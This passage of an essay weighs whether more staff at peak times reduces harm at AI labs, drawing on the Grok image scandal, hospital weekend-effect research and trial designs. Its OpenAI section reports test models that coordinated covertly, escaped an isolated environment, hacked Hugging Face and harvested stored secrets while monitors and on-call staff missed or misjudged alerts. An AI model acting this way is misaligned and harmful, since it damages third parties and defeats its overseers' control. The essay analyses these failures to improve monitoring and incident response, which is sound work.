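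A lab would also need a long record to know how good its forecasts are. With ten serious incidents a year, about three would fall on weekends and holidays by chance alone. Five or more would fall then in about one year in six even if the calendar made no difference, so a lab can't reliably distinguish a ratio of 1.7 from a ratio of 1 with a single year of data. Labs could get an answer sooner by pooling their incident dates, but they would have to correct for staffing. A team that watches more closely in launch weeks will find more incidents then, which will make those weeks look more dangerous than they are.

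## Two failures over holidays and weekends: Grok and OpenAI's test models

Two cases have unusually full records of what the people on duty did about a failure, which incident dates alone can't show. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted huge numbers of sexualised images of real people around New Year 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after staff had already answered two weekend alerts about the same kind of test.

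The time until somebody contains an event, *W* in Little's law, consists of four delays:

*W* = time to notice + time to recognise + time to decide + time to stop.

Extra people on duty mainly shorten the first. The others depend more on what those people know, which tools they have and who has the authority to act.

### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

Grok has a public account on X, xAI's social media platform. Users could tag it under someone's photo, ask for a change, and get the altered picture in a public reply. On December 24, 2025, Musk announced a feature for editing images and videos on X, which worked without the original poster's permission or knowledge. Requests to undress women and girls rose sharply between December 28 and 31, according to the day-by-day timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

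Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from then until January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of these contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used a broader definition and estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated the latter figure from 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500.

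| Date | Outside the company | X, xAI and Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, December 24 | | Musk announces the editing feature |
| Sunday, December 28, to Wednesday, December 31 | requests to undress people spread | Musk shares the bikini picture |
| Thursday, January 1 | a user complains that the feature works on children | an xAI employee replies that the team is looking into tighter guardrails |
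| Friday, January 2 | India demands a report within 72 hours; French prosecutors promise to investigate | Musk responds with a laughing emoji |
| Saturday, January 3 | Malaysia's regulator announces an investigation | X's safety account makes its first official statement |
| Monday, January 5 | Ofcom says it has made urgent contact with X and xAI | |
| Thursday, January 8 | | X limits image creation by Grok's account to paying users |
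| Wednesday, January 14 | | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |

The January 3 statement came after nearly a week of complaints. It threatened suspension and legal consequences for users who asked for illegal images but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

The company had seemed to respond sooner. An apology for an image of two young girls circulated widely, but Gizmodo's *People Spent the Holidays Asking Grok to Generate Sexual Images of Children* pointed out that the chatbot had generated it at a user's request. The chatbot also wrote a January 2 post about "lapses in safeguards" at a user's request, and Fatimah (2026) quoted it near the top of the news report *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. When a chatbot answers complaints about itself,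 people can think somebody is handling those complaints when nobody is.

Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the block announced on January 14 covered everyone on X, including paying users. Grok's separate app and website were still producing nude images of real people the next day, and on X the Grok account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards.

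### Who was there to object

xAI's AI safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms such as the use of Grok to build cyberweapons, consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Comparable teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. These figures come from two people who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation. A few senior leaders held other important safety responsibilities, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. According to Gold, in CNN's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, they were the head of product safety, the leader of a team working on safety in the later stages of training, and the person in charge of the model's personality and behaviour.

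In November 2025, The Information's *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk's Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* reported that X had also laid off half of its trust and safety engineers the month before. The team had fewer than 20 members before the cut, so fewer than 10 remained, down from more than 100 before Musk bought the company in 2022. These engineers built and ran the systems for fighting spam, influence campaigns and illegal content.

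X's remaining safety staff had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, according to Gold's sources. Team members repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images but had trouble working out which team at xAI to contact, Siddiqui and colleagues reported.

Several accounts also describe resistance from xAI's leadership. At a meeting in the weeks before the surge, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator, according to one of Gold's sources. A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that an engineer, Devin Kim, is suing xAI. He claims that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before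 he was due to present them to its leaders.

Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people or from one side of a lawsuit. xAI didn't answer the *Post*'s questions and sent CNN an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that if somebody tricks it, xAI fixes the bug immediately.

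### Would more people have stopped the images?

More reviewers would have made little difference once the surge began, because Grok's account was posting about 490,000 images a day. At ten seconds each, checking them all would have taken about 1,360 hours of work a day, or 170 eight-hour shifts. Software could have checked them, and Gold quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that suitable guardrails exist. Adler added that they slow the model down, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. A company has to be willing to accept those drawbacks, however many engineers it has.

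An earlier decision would have done much more. If X had limited the feature on January 3 instead of January 8, it might have prevented 800,000 to 1.4 million sexualised images, minus any that paying users still made. Turning the feature off altogether would have prevented more. These figures are based on published estimates of about 160,000 images a day (from a count of 6,700 an hour on January 5 and 6) and about 270,000 a day (from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million over 11 days).

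The holiday may explain part of the delay, but probably not most of it. The block came on January 14, 17 days after December 28, and nine of those days fell after Monday, January 5, when most offices were open again. Some staff were also working during the holiday. An xAI employee answered a complaint on New Year's Day, and Gizmodo reported in the first days of January that X had disabled the tab on Grok's profile that collected its images. So someone was able to change the product, but the change made the images harder to browse without stopping Grok from making them.

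xAI wasn't short of long hours either. Siddiqui and colleagues report that after Musk's return in spring 2025, work regularly ran into nights and weekends, and managers advised some employees not to take holidays in late spring or early summer. But the company was using those hours to make Grok more popular.

The best argument for more staff is that a larger team could have built and tested a filter in the months before Christmas. Users had been asking Grok to undress people since at least the spring. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that it complied about 90% of the time, and a June post about such requests got more than 27 million views. The senior people who left in December might also have had enough standing to delay the launch. xAI evidently saw a need, since it advertised new safety jobs after the scandal. But management hadn't acted on the existing staff's correct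 warning, so a larger team might only have repeated it.

A change freeze might have been more useful. A freeze from December 18 to January 4, as in the earlier example, would have kept xAI from launching the editing feature on Christmas Eve. It wouldn't have fixed the underlying weakness, which users were already exploiting, but a surge in mid-January would at least have come when staff were back at work. The freeze would also have needed the consent of the same leaders who wanted fewer restrictions.

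### OpenAI, May to July 2026

OpenAI's case is better documented because the company published an account with dates, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of what happened, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

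In such a test, many copies of a model work at once, each on its own task. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that about 1,200 copies left messages for one another on a shared server, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face to look for the answers.

| Date and time (UTC) | The models | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| around Tuesday, May 26 | exchange messages and reach the internet during training | an internal team notices some of this |
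| Saturday, June 27 | set off an alert | trace it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| Saturday, July 4 | overload the shared server, which fails late in the day | |
| Sunday, July 5 | | answer a second alert, open a security incident and take the server offline |
| Tuesday, July 7 | | resume the hacking tests |
| Wednesday, July 8, 00:06 | reach the internet again | |
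| Saturday, July 11, to Monday, July 13 | break into Hugging Face | |
| Friday, July 17 | | ask Hugging Face, which has disclosed a break-in, whether OpenAI's own data is affected |
| Sunday, July 19, 12:03 | set off a third alert | |
| Sunday, July 19, 17:37 | | begin stopping the runs |
| Monday, July 20 | | connect the models to the break-in and tell Hugging Face |

By the end, the models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, unaware that its own models were responsible.

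### Would more people have stopped the break-in?

Staff were on duty on June 27 and investigated the alert. They correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the models were using the server as a message board and to move through the network. They then advised letting the run continue. The models had gained administrator access to the server the day before, but staff didn't learn this until July 5.

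Two more responders with the same information would probably have given the same advice, but someone who knew what another team had seen in May might have judged the alert differently. It isn't known why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, and *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that the company's account includes none of its employees' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that they expected a test of hacking skill to look like hacking. If so, they needed to know where the test's limits were more than they needed extra colleagues.

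The response on July 5 was quick, especially for the Sunday after Independence Day. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt server running at 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't know about the message board or how much the communication between models mattered. Staff handled it as an ordinary security problem and repaired the server, and the tests resumed on Tuesday.

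The models were back on the internet just after midnight UTC, which was still Tuesday afternoon in California, so it is doubtful that stopping the run on June 27 alone would have been enough. Unless somebody had also recognised what the models were doing, OpenAI would probably have restarted the tests a few days later, as it did in July.

OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between July 5 and July 19, so more people on call during the break-in would have had nothing to respond to. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But a page only helps if the person who receives it recognises the danger.

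July 19 is the only date when having more staff on duty might have made a clear difference. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, or 5:03 on a Sunday morning in California, and staff began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes later. Before they did, the models read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, starting at 14:43 UTC. They took control of one of the underlying machines at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. OpenAI's published timeline doesn't show when somebody first opened the alert, how long the diagnosis took or whether anyone had to wait for permission. Without those details, we can't tell whether OpenAI needed a better night rota, because nobody had read the alert, or a clearer rule, because staff had read it but disagreed about what to do.

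A faster response on July 19 would have protected OpenAI's own systems but not Hugging Face, where the break-in had ended six days earlier.

### What the weekends prove

All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend. If alerts were independent and equally likely on any day, the chance of that would be (2/7)³, or about 2%. But these alerts weren't independent, since they came from the same series of tests and the second followed the collapse of a server that models had been overloading for days.

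In California time, the models first obtained Hugging Face's internal data at 9:38 p.m. on Friday, July 10, and the last dated step against the company came at 5:54 p.m. on Sunday. OpenAI's account gives no sign that the models chose those hours because few defenders are at work, as a ransomware group might. They had been looking for the answers since Wednesday and kept going when the weekend came.

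Some of the most important mistakes happened on ordinary working days, so having everybody at work wasn't enough to ensure a quick response. A team noticed the messages and internet access around May 26, in the middle of a working week. OpenAI restarted the tests on a Tuesday, and nobody detected the models' renewed internet access on the Wednesday, Thursday or Friday before the break-in. At X, more than a week passed between the end of the holidays and the general block.

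Neither case shows how common such failures are. This section covers only failures over holidays and weekends, so it would omit weekday failures and incidents that a weekend shift contained quickly. A fair comparison would need response times and staffing for all serious alerts, which neither company has published.

Outside scrutiny of OpenAI's response has been limited. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research scientist spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers events from June 26 to July 13, so the account of July 19 comes only from OpenAI.

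Official inquiries may produce more evidence. By November 2026, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, urge investigators to examine management's decisions and the design of the test environment, and warn that talk of "rogue" models could give OpenAI a defence. The dates support at least the call to examine management's decisions, because people decided to let the run continue in June and to restart the tests in July. Records of who made those decisions, and what they had been told, would show more about staffing than further study of the models.

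### How OpenAI changed its response

OpenAI's changes address all four delays. To notice problems sooner, it expanded its use of software that monitors a model's written reasoning and actions. The software had mostly covered employees' use of coding models rather than training and tests. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the software finding something worrying. By November the monitoring covered all internal uses in which a model has access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

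OpenAI said in August that it was writing severity levels for model behaviour to help staff recognise problems. The levels would specify which signs staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between models, and which teams must take part. Under rules like these, the staff on call on June 27 would have had to bring in someone who studies model behaviour, because they had already seen the message board.

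OpenAI also promised to settle who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The authority to approve a restart matters because of July 7. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. That could give somebody a reason to ask, before a restart, what the models had been doing, although the guidelines are for training and ExploitGym was a test.

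OpenAI was slow to stop the models even after deciding to do so. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work using the family of research models, but on July 29 it found another version still running. On November 9 it introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Staff can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice and recognise a problem and decide to stop the model, which took more than five and a half hours on July 19.

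The rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes is meant to shorten that longer delay. If it had applied on July 19 and someone had been paged as soon as the alert came in, the runs would have stopped at about 12:33, more than two hours before the models began reading the stored secrets. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. By November, its systems automatically halted research work if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, so the response to that particular danger no longer depends on someone being awake.

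These changes reduce the number of people a lab needs on a quiet Sunday, but staff still need to use judgement. On June 27, staff correctly attributed their alert to a hacking test. Under the new rule, they would have to show conclusively that the alert was a false positive. Whether "it's only a test" would count depends on how OpenAI wrote its severity levels, which it hadn't finished when it published its account in August.

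## Does more staff at the peak reduce harm?

Extra reviewers shorten a queue, as Erlang's formula shows, but that prevents harm only if the wait was causing it. Comparing busy weeks with quiet ones won't show whether extra staff reduce harm, because managers add staff when they expect trouble. A lab that doubles its team for every launch may well have the most incidents in its best-staffed weeks.

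The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides when the extra staff work. The next best comes from comparing organisations that changed their staffing with similar ones that didn't. Studies of many organisations at a single point in time are weaker, and accounts of individual failures are weaker still. Hospitals have produced all four kinds of evidence, since they record each death and most have fewer senior doctors working at weekends.

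### The weekend effect

Patients admitted to hospital at a weekend are more likely to die than those admitted on a weekday. Bell and Redelmeier first reported this weekend effect in 2001, for 23 of the 100 leading causes of death in Canada. They suspected a shortage of senior doctors but couldn't rule out that weekend patients were sicker. England's health secretary later blamed the shortage outright, and the government began a policy of "seven-day services" estimated to cost £1.07 billion to £1.43 billion.

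The HiSLAC project (High-intensity Specialist-Led Acute Care) used that policy to test the explanation. Its first results appeared in *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England* (Aldridge, Bion and colleagues, 2016). The researchers asked specialists (senior doctors) at 115 hospital trusts, which run England's public hospitals, how many hours they had spent on emergency patients on one Sunday and one Wednesday in June 2014. The typical trust had 48% as many specialist hours per emergency admission on the Sunday as on the Wednesday.

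The odds of death were 10% higher for weekend patients, after adjustment for age, diagnosis and other recorded differences. There was almost no correlation (−0.04) between a trust's drop in staffing and the size of its weekend effect. If thin staffing had caused the extra deaths, the trusts with the biggest drop should have had the biggest effect.

That result alone doesn't rule out staffing as a cause. Only 45% of the doctors answered, and errors in measuring staffing tend to hide a real correlation. No trust had as many specialist hours per patient on the Sunday as on the Wednesday, so the study couldn't show what full weekend staffing would do.

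The project continued for five years, and *Increasing specialist intensity at weekends to improve outcomes for patients* (Bion, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) concluded that a lack of specialists did not appear to cause the weekend effect. Weekend patients were more severely ill, had more long-term conditions and were more likely to be near the end of life. Family doctors referred about two-thirds fewer patients directly to hospital at weekends. *Sicker patients account for the weekend mortality effect among adult emergency admissions* (Sun, Girling and colleagues, 2018) bases the conclusion in its title on four years of admissions to one large trust, using measurements such as pulse and blood pressure that national records lack.

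Hospitals also admitted a smaller share of emergency department patients at weekends, which can create a weekend effect without any extra deaths. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients on a weekday and four die, a rate of 4%. If the same 100 people arrive on a Sunday and doctors send home the 14 who are least ill, the same four deaths among 86 admitted patients give a rate of 4.7%, which is 16% higher. That happens to match the average weekend effect the project's researchers found when they pooled studies from around the world.

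AI labs could make the same mistake. If holiday reviewers look only at the most serious alerts, the alerts they handle will turn out worse on average than usual, even if they handle them equally well.

The English findings may not hold everywhere. *The Weekend Effect on In-Hospital Mortality* (2025) covers 13 years on a Slovak hospital ward and reports 31% higher odds of death for weekend patients after adjustment. *Weekend effect on 30-day mortality for ischemic and hemorrhagic stroke* (2023) found more weekend deaths from strokes caused by bleeding, even after adjusting for severity and available services. Some emergencies may depend more than others on who is at work. But illness that the records don't capture could still explain the excess deaths, so the stronger test is to add staff and see whether fewer patients die.

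### What happened when hospitals changed their staffing

*Do expanded seven-day NHS services improve clinical outcomes?* (Gan, Wong and colleagues, 2017) compared 79 English trusts that began introducing seven-day services in 2013–14 with 80 that hadn't. Over the next two years, death rates, lengths of stay and emergency waiting times changed by similar amounts in both groups. The comparison was crude because it counted any seven-day change, even weekend outpatient clinics, and measured deaths across the whole week. Gan and colleagues also suggest that trusts without new money may have improved weekend services by weakening weekday ones. Similarly, a lab that borrows staff for a launch risks weakening its safety work in ordinary weeks.

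Some of the HiSLAC researchers looked for mistakes instead of deaths. In Bion, Aldridge and colleagues' *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* (2020), 79 doctors reviewed 4,000 patient records from 20 trusts, half from before the policy and half from after it began. They found about 0.41 errors per patient on both weekends and weekdays. The error rate fell by 22% between the two periods, but it fell on weekdays as well as weekends, so more weekend doctors can't be the whole explanation.

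The same records contain the best hint that weekend staffing helps. Trusts with a smaller weekend drop in specialists tended to have a smaller drop in the quality of care, with a correlation of −0.43. With only 20 trusts, that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, about −0.44. Reviewers also often disagreed about the same record, which makes a real relationship harder to detect.

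*Implementation of a seven-day hospitalist program* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a more definite change at a hospital in Taiwan. From January 2010, three senior doctors visited their patients on a ward at weekends, up from one. Before the change, 11.3% of weekend patients died, compared with 6.2% of weekday patients. Afterwards the rates were 9.9% and 9.1%, which almost closed the gap. But about two-thirds of the narrowing came from a rise in the weekday death rate, probably because the new ward took frailer patients. Among 90 weekend patients from each period with similar characteristics, 10 died before the change and eight after it, a difference that could easily be chance.

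Two groups of researchers randomised the staffing. In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) randomly chose which weeks of a year a Philadelphia hospital's intensive care unit would have a specialist present all night. In the other weeks, the daytime specialists were available by phone. Three junior doctors were there every night. Of the patients who arrived in weeks with a night specialist, 19% died in the unit, compared with 18% in the other weeks. The result is compatible with anything from 10% fewer deaths to 28% more, so the trial doesn't exclude a small benefit. Most of the junior doctors who answered a survey believed that the night specialists had improved care, which is a reason not to judge a surge by asking the people who worked in it.

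*Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services* (Haines, Bowles and colleagues, 2017) reports two trials at two Melbourne hospitals. The first withdrew weekend physiotherapists, social workers and similar staff from 12 wards, one ward at a time in random order. The second introduced a redesigned weekend service the same way. Patients stayed an estimated 1.3 days longer after the original service ended, which suggests that it had helped, but they also stayed 1.6 days longer once the new service began. The researchers adjusted for changes over time, but stays may have lengthened in both trials because staff needed time to get used to each new system.

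The table lists these studies from the strongest design to the weakest.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kerlin and colleagues | random weeks with a night specialist on the unit or on the phone | no clear difference in deaths or length of stay |
| Haines and colleagues | wards that lost and regained weekend staff in random order | conflicting results for length of stay, no sign of fewer adverse events with weekend staff |
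| Gan and colleagues | trusts with and without seven-day changes, over time | no clear difference |
| Hsu and colleagues | one hospital before and after adding senior weekend doctors | weekend gap closed, no clear fall in weekend deaths |
| Bion and colleagues | errors and care quality at 20 trusts, before and after the policy | no weekend gap on average, a possible link between staffing and quality |
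| Aldridge and colleagues | weekend staffing and weekend deaths at 115 trusts, in one year | no correlation |

None of these studies shows that adding staff when few were on duty saved lives. But all the hospitals kept doctors and nurses on duty throughout, so the studies show only the effect of adding staff to existing cover. They provide no evidence for leaving a post empty, as some organisations in Semperis' survey did at weekends.

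Extra staff can also be worth having even if they don't prevent serious harm. Bion and colleagues estimated that raising weekend specialist cover to weekday levels could be cost-effective because patients would go home sooner. Similarly, a lab with more staff could clear routine alerts faster, which would help users whose accounts were wrongly suspended.

### From one patient to every user

The Philadelphia trial is the closest match to a lab's choice between keeping a specialist at a desk and having one on call. Its results favour having one on call, but the junior doctors were well trained, and the hospital expected them to discuss each new patient and each crisis with a more senior doctor within an hour. A lab doesn't meet these conditions if its night reviewers can't recognise a biological threat or don't know whom to call.

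The hospital analogy is weaker for faults in the model itself. A doctor's decision usually helps one patient, while one decision at a lab can protect every user. Suppose a flaw harms 20 people an hour. Someone who can switch off the feature five hours sooner prevents 100 cases, while a reviewer who bans two accounts an hour bans 10 in that time. Hospital studies therefore probably understate the value of having one authorised person available, and provide much less evidence about the value of a sixth or seventh reviewer. People also hesitate to use this power because a mistaken shutdown affects every user. If a lab has published a model's weights (the files needed to run it), nobody can switch off the copies.

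### Facebook after the 2020 election

Social media companies can also act on millions of accounts at once. Before the US election of November 3, 2020, Facebook prepared emergency measures it called "break the glass" to slow the spread of dangerous or violent content, and it switched some of them on around the vote. As many as 22 were off again at some point after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet described in an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Facebook turned to the measures again after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

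Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked company documents, said that Facebook dropped the measures as soon as the election was over, putting growth ahead of safety. According to Facebook's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), however, the company turned some measures off gradually, as signals such as the volume of reported content returned to normal, and kept many in place until the inauguration on January 20. A spokesperson quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette said that the measures Facebook needed stayed in place until well into February.

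Even if Facebook's account is right, the company was watching the wrong signals. Its internal analysis, quoted by Fortune (2021), found that an early focus on individual violations "made us miss the harm in the broader network" of Stop the Steal groups, which claimed that Trump had really won the election. A growing movement can be dangerous even if few of its posts break a rule, so reports of rule-breaking posts can return to normal while the danger rises. Facebook understood the movement's scale only after the riot, according to NPR (2021).

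Facebook had also sent its election experts to other work by then. The riot came 64 days after the vote. A company that followed only the one-month minimum in the European Commission's later guidelines would have stood down on December 3.

It is harder to say whether keeping every measure on would have prevented violence. Fortune reports that Facebook didn't use its most powerful measures until the violence had begun, so nobody knows what effect they would have had earlier. Facebook did use some weaker measures, removing some Stop the Steal groups and limiting how many people a member could invite. But backup groups replaced the removed ones and the movement still grew substantially, according to an internal memo quoted by Media Matters, an advocacy group that had itself reported on Stop the Steal before the riot. Another internal review called enforcement "piecemeal". A January 19 report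 by the Tech Transparency Project, an outside watchdog, also linked Facebook's groups feature to the movement's growth, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*.

We can't compare this with a case in which Facebook kept its measures on, so it is weak evidence about their effect. It is better evidence about when to end extra staffing. A lab that ends its extra launch staffing once the number of flagged conversations returns to normal could miss a slow campaign in which no single conversation looks bad enough to flag.

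### Twitter's unused policy

Twitter staff warned of violence two months before the January 6 riot, according to *The Second Insurrection That Wasn't* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2024) by Anika Collier Navaroli, who was a senior policy official there at the time. After Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by" in a September debate, Navaroli's team drafted a policy on coded language that incites violence. In November they took it to Del Harvey, the head of trust and safety, with hundreds of example tweets and a warning that people were going to start shooting each other.

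Harvey told the team not to adopt the policy or remove the tweets. She later explained that she had not wanted to overstep, since somebody drinking before a concert might use a phrase such as "locked and loaded". Navaroli says nobody on the team ever saw it used that way. On January 6, with rioters in the Capitol, managers asked for help, and Navaroli updated the abandoned draft. Within hours, moderators had instructions they could use.

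So the policy went unfinished for at least five weeks, although finishing it took less than a day. More reviewers in December would have had no rule to apply. This account is one participant's recollection, and Harvey's worry about false alarms was reasonable even if her judgment was wrong. It's unclear whether removing the tweets would have kept anyone away from the Capitol. But as at xAI, adding people who could only repeat the warning would have achieved little.

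An AI lab can act on such a decision faster than Twitter could, because it can change a classifier or withdraw a feature without teaching moderators a new rule. As the technical step gets faster, waiting for someone to decide makes up more of the delay.

### Nights and weekends in security operations

Security teams should be able to provide a closer comparison, since they handle the same kinds of alert day and night. But the surveys and case records described earlier mostly cover when attacks happen and how many people are at work. They don't show how much longer the same attack takes to detect and contain at 3 a.m. on a Sunday than at 3 p.m. on a Wednesday.

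Sophos found that ransomware went off about three times as often per hour outside business hours, which allows a rough upper estimate of what daytime cover achieves. Attackers may try equally often at all hours while daytime staff stop more of them, because an attack that fails early is less likely to end up among a company's ransomware cases. If that were the whole explanation, daytime staff would be stopping about 68% of the attacks that would succeed at night. If attackers simply prefer the night, the true figure could be far lower, or even zero.

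OpenAI's published response times don't show whether more staff reduces harm, because all three of its alerts came at weekends and there is no weekday response to compare them with.

### A test for AI labs

As a first comparison, a lab could use its existing records to check how long staff took to open and resolve alerts on weekday and weekend afternoons. It would compare alerts of the same severity that were triggered by the same classifier rule. Alerts from routine misuse would work best, because skilled attackers may choose when to act.

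To find out whether extra staff help during launches, the lab would have to assign them to launches at random. If it had 12 launches a year, it could group them in consecutive pairs and toss a coin to decide which launch in each pair gets two extra trained reviewers for three weeks. The other would get the usual launch team, so no launch would have less cover than it does now. This would add 36 person-weeks of work a year, about a third of what two permanent reviewers would provide.

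The main measure would be the time from the start of each incident to its containment, split into the time taken to notice the problem, recognise it as an incident, decide what to do and stop it. Counting incidents would mislead, because a larger team finds more of them. The lab should also record how many harmful answers the model gave before containment, since a faster response to trivial cases might not reduce harm.

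If average containment times typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 between launches for other reasons, a one-year trial covering twelve launches would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if the extra reviewers cut the time by at least about 60%. The trial could miss a smaller improvement that was still well worth paying for, so the lab would have to run it for several years or pool its results with other labs'.

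For ordinary account reviews, the lab could learn faster by randomly dividing users between two review teams during the same launch, one with more reviewers per alert. Both teams would face the same model and news, and each launch would supply hundreds of cases. This comparison wouldn't work for a flaw in the model, because a fix by either team protects all users.

Drills could cover the rarer emergencies. A red-teamer would plant a harmless imitation of a serious incident at a random hour, without telling the people on duty. The lab would know exactly when each drill began, which it rarely knows for real incidents. If it ran 48 drills a year, half of them during periods of extra staffing, and response times varied by a factor of about 2.2, it could reliably detect a cut in response times of about half.

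The same trial could test whether giving the shift lead more authority shortens the response. In half of the launches, again chosen at random and balanced across the two staffing levels, the shift lead could withdraw a feature without asking an executive. The lab could then use all 12 launches for both comparisons, six against six for staffing and six against six for authority. If the extra authority shortened the response more than the extra staff did, the lab could improve its cover without hiring anybody.

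The hospital trials suggest two precautions. The lab should switch the extra staff on and off throughout the year, because the effect of a one-way change like Melbourne's is easy to confuse with a trend. It should also include the holidays, when its cover is thinnest. Kerlin and colleagues didn't randomise staffing from December 17 to January 2 and left out patients who arrived then, and a lab that did the same would learn nothing about those weeks. If it had no extra reviewers to assign over the holidays, it could still run drills.

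## Can trained people be found in time, and can AI monitors fill the gap?

A lab can add reviewers for a launch only if it can find people who already know the work or train others in time. How hard that is depends mainly on the task.

### How long a newcomer needs

Content review is the quickest to learn. Facebook said in 2018 that new reviewers got at least 80 hours with an instructor, followed by practice on a copy of the real system. A company that knows the date of an election can therefore hire reviewers about a month ahead and have them ready.

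Abuse investigators take longer to train because they have to link accounts, recognise attackers' methods and find evidence in the company's own records. Published training times for this work are scarce. The best comparison is probably the three to nine months that Google's reliability teams allow before a new hire goes on call, since those engineers also have to learn one company's systems.

Red-teaming in biology or cybersecurity takes years to learn, but experts have done most of that learning before an AI lab hires them. A virologist knows which steps in growing a dangerous virus usually go wrong, and no lab could teach that to a generalist before a launch. Once hired, the virologist can start questioning a model within days, because the work requires little knowledge of the lab's internal systems.

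Judging a model's misbehaviour is the hardest skill to hire for because no established profession teaches it. If a model conceals a failed command, someone has to decide whether it was confused, cutting corners or trying to deceive, and it helps to have seen how earlier models behaved. The staff who answered OpenAI's alert on June 27 could trace the activity to its source but let it continue.

### Brooks's law

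Fred Brooks, who led development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers produce little at first, and training them takes time from the people already doing the work. Members of larger teams also spend more time keeping each other informed. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from six people to 12 raises the number of pairs from 15 to 66.

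The teaching cost is easy to put into a formula. Suppose a newcomer needs *N* weeks to learn a job. During that time the newcomer does a share *p* of an experienced colleague's work and takes up a share *m* of a colleague's time. If the newcomer starts on the first day of a peak that lasts *D* weeks, and *D* is longer than *N*, the team gains

*G* = (*D* − *N*) + (*p* − *m*)*N*

weeks of experienced work. In a peak shorter than *N*, the gain is (*p* − *m*)*D*, which is negative whenever the newcomer costs more time than they save.

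The table applies this to four people. The 13 and 39 weeks are Google's range, and the other figures are invented.

| Person who starts on the first day of the peak | *N* | *p* | *m* | When the team gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content reviewer, taught in a class of ten | 3 weeks | 0 | 0.1 | if the peak lasts more than 3.3 weeks |
| Investigator who learns quickly | 13 weeks | 0.25 | 0.5 | if it lasts more than 16 weeks |
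| Investigator who learns slowly | 39 weeks | 0.25 | 0.5 | if it lasts more than 49 weeks |
| Experienced biologist testing a model | 1 week | 0.5 | 0.2 | from the first day |

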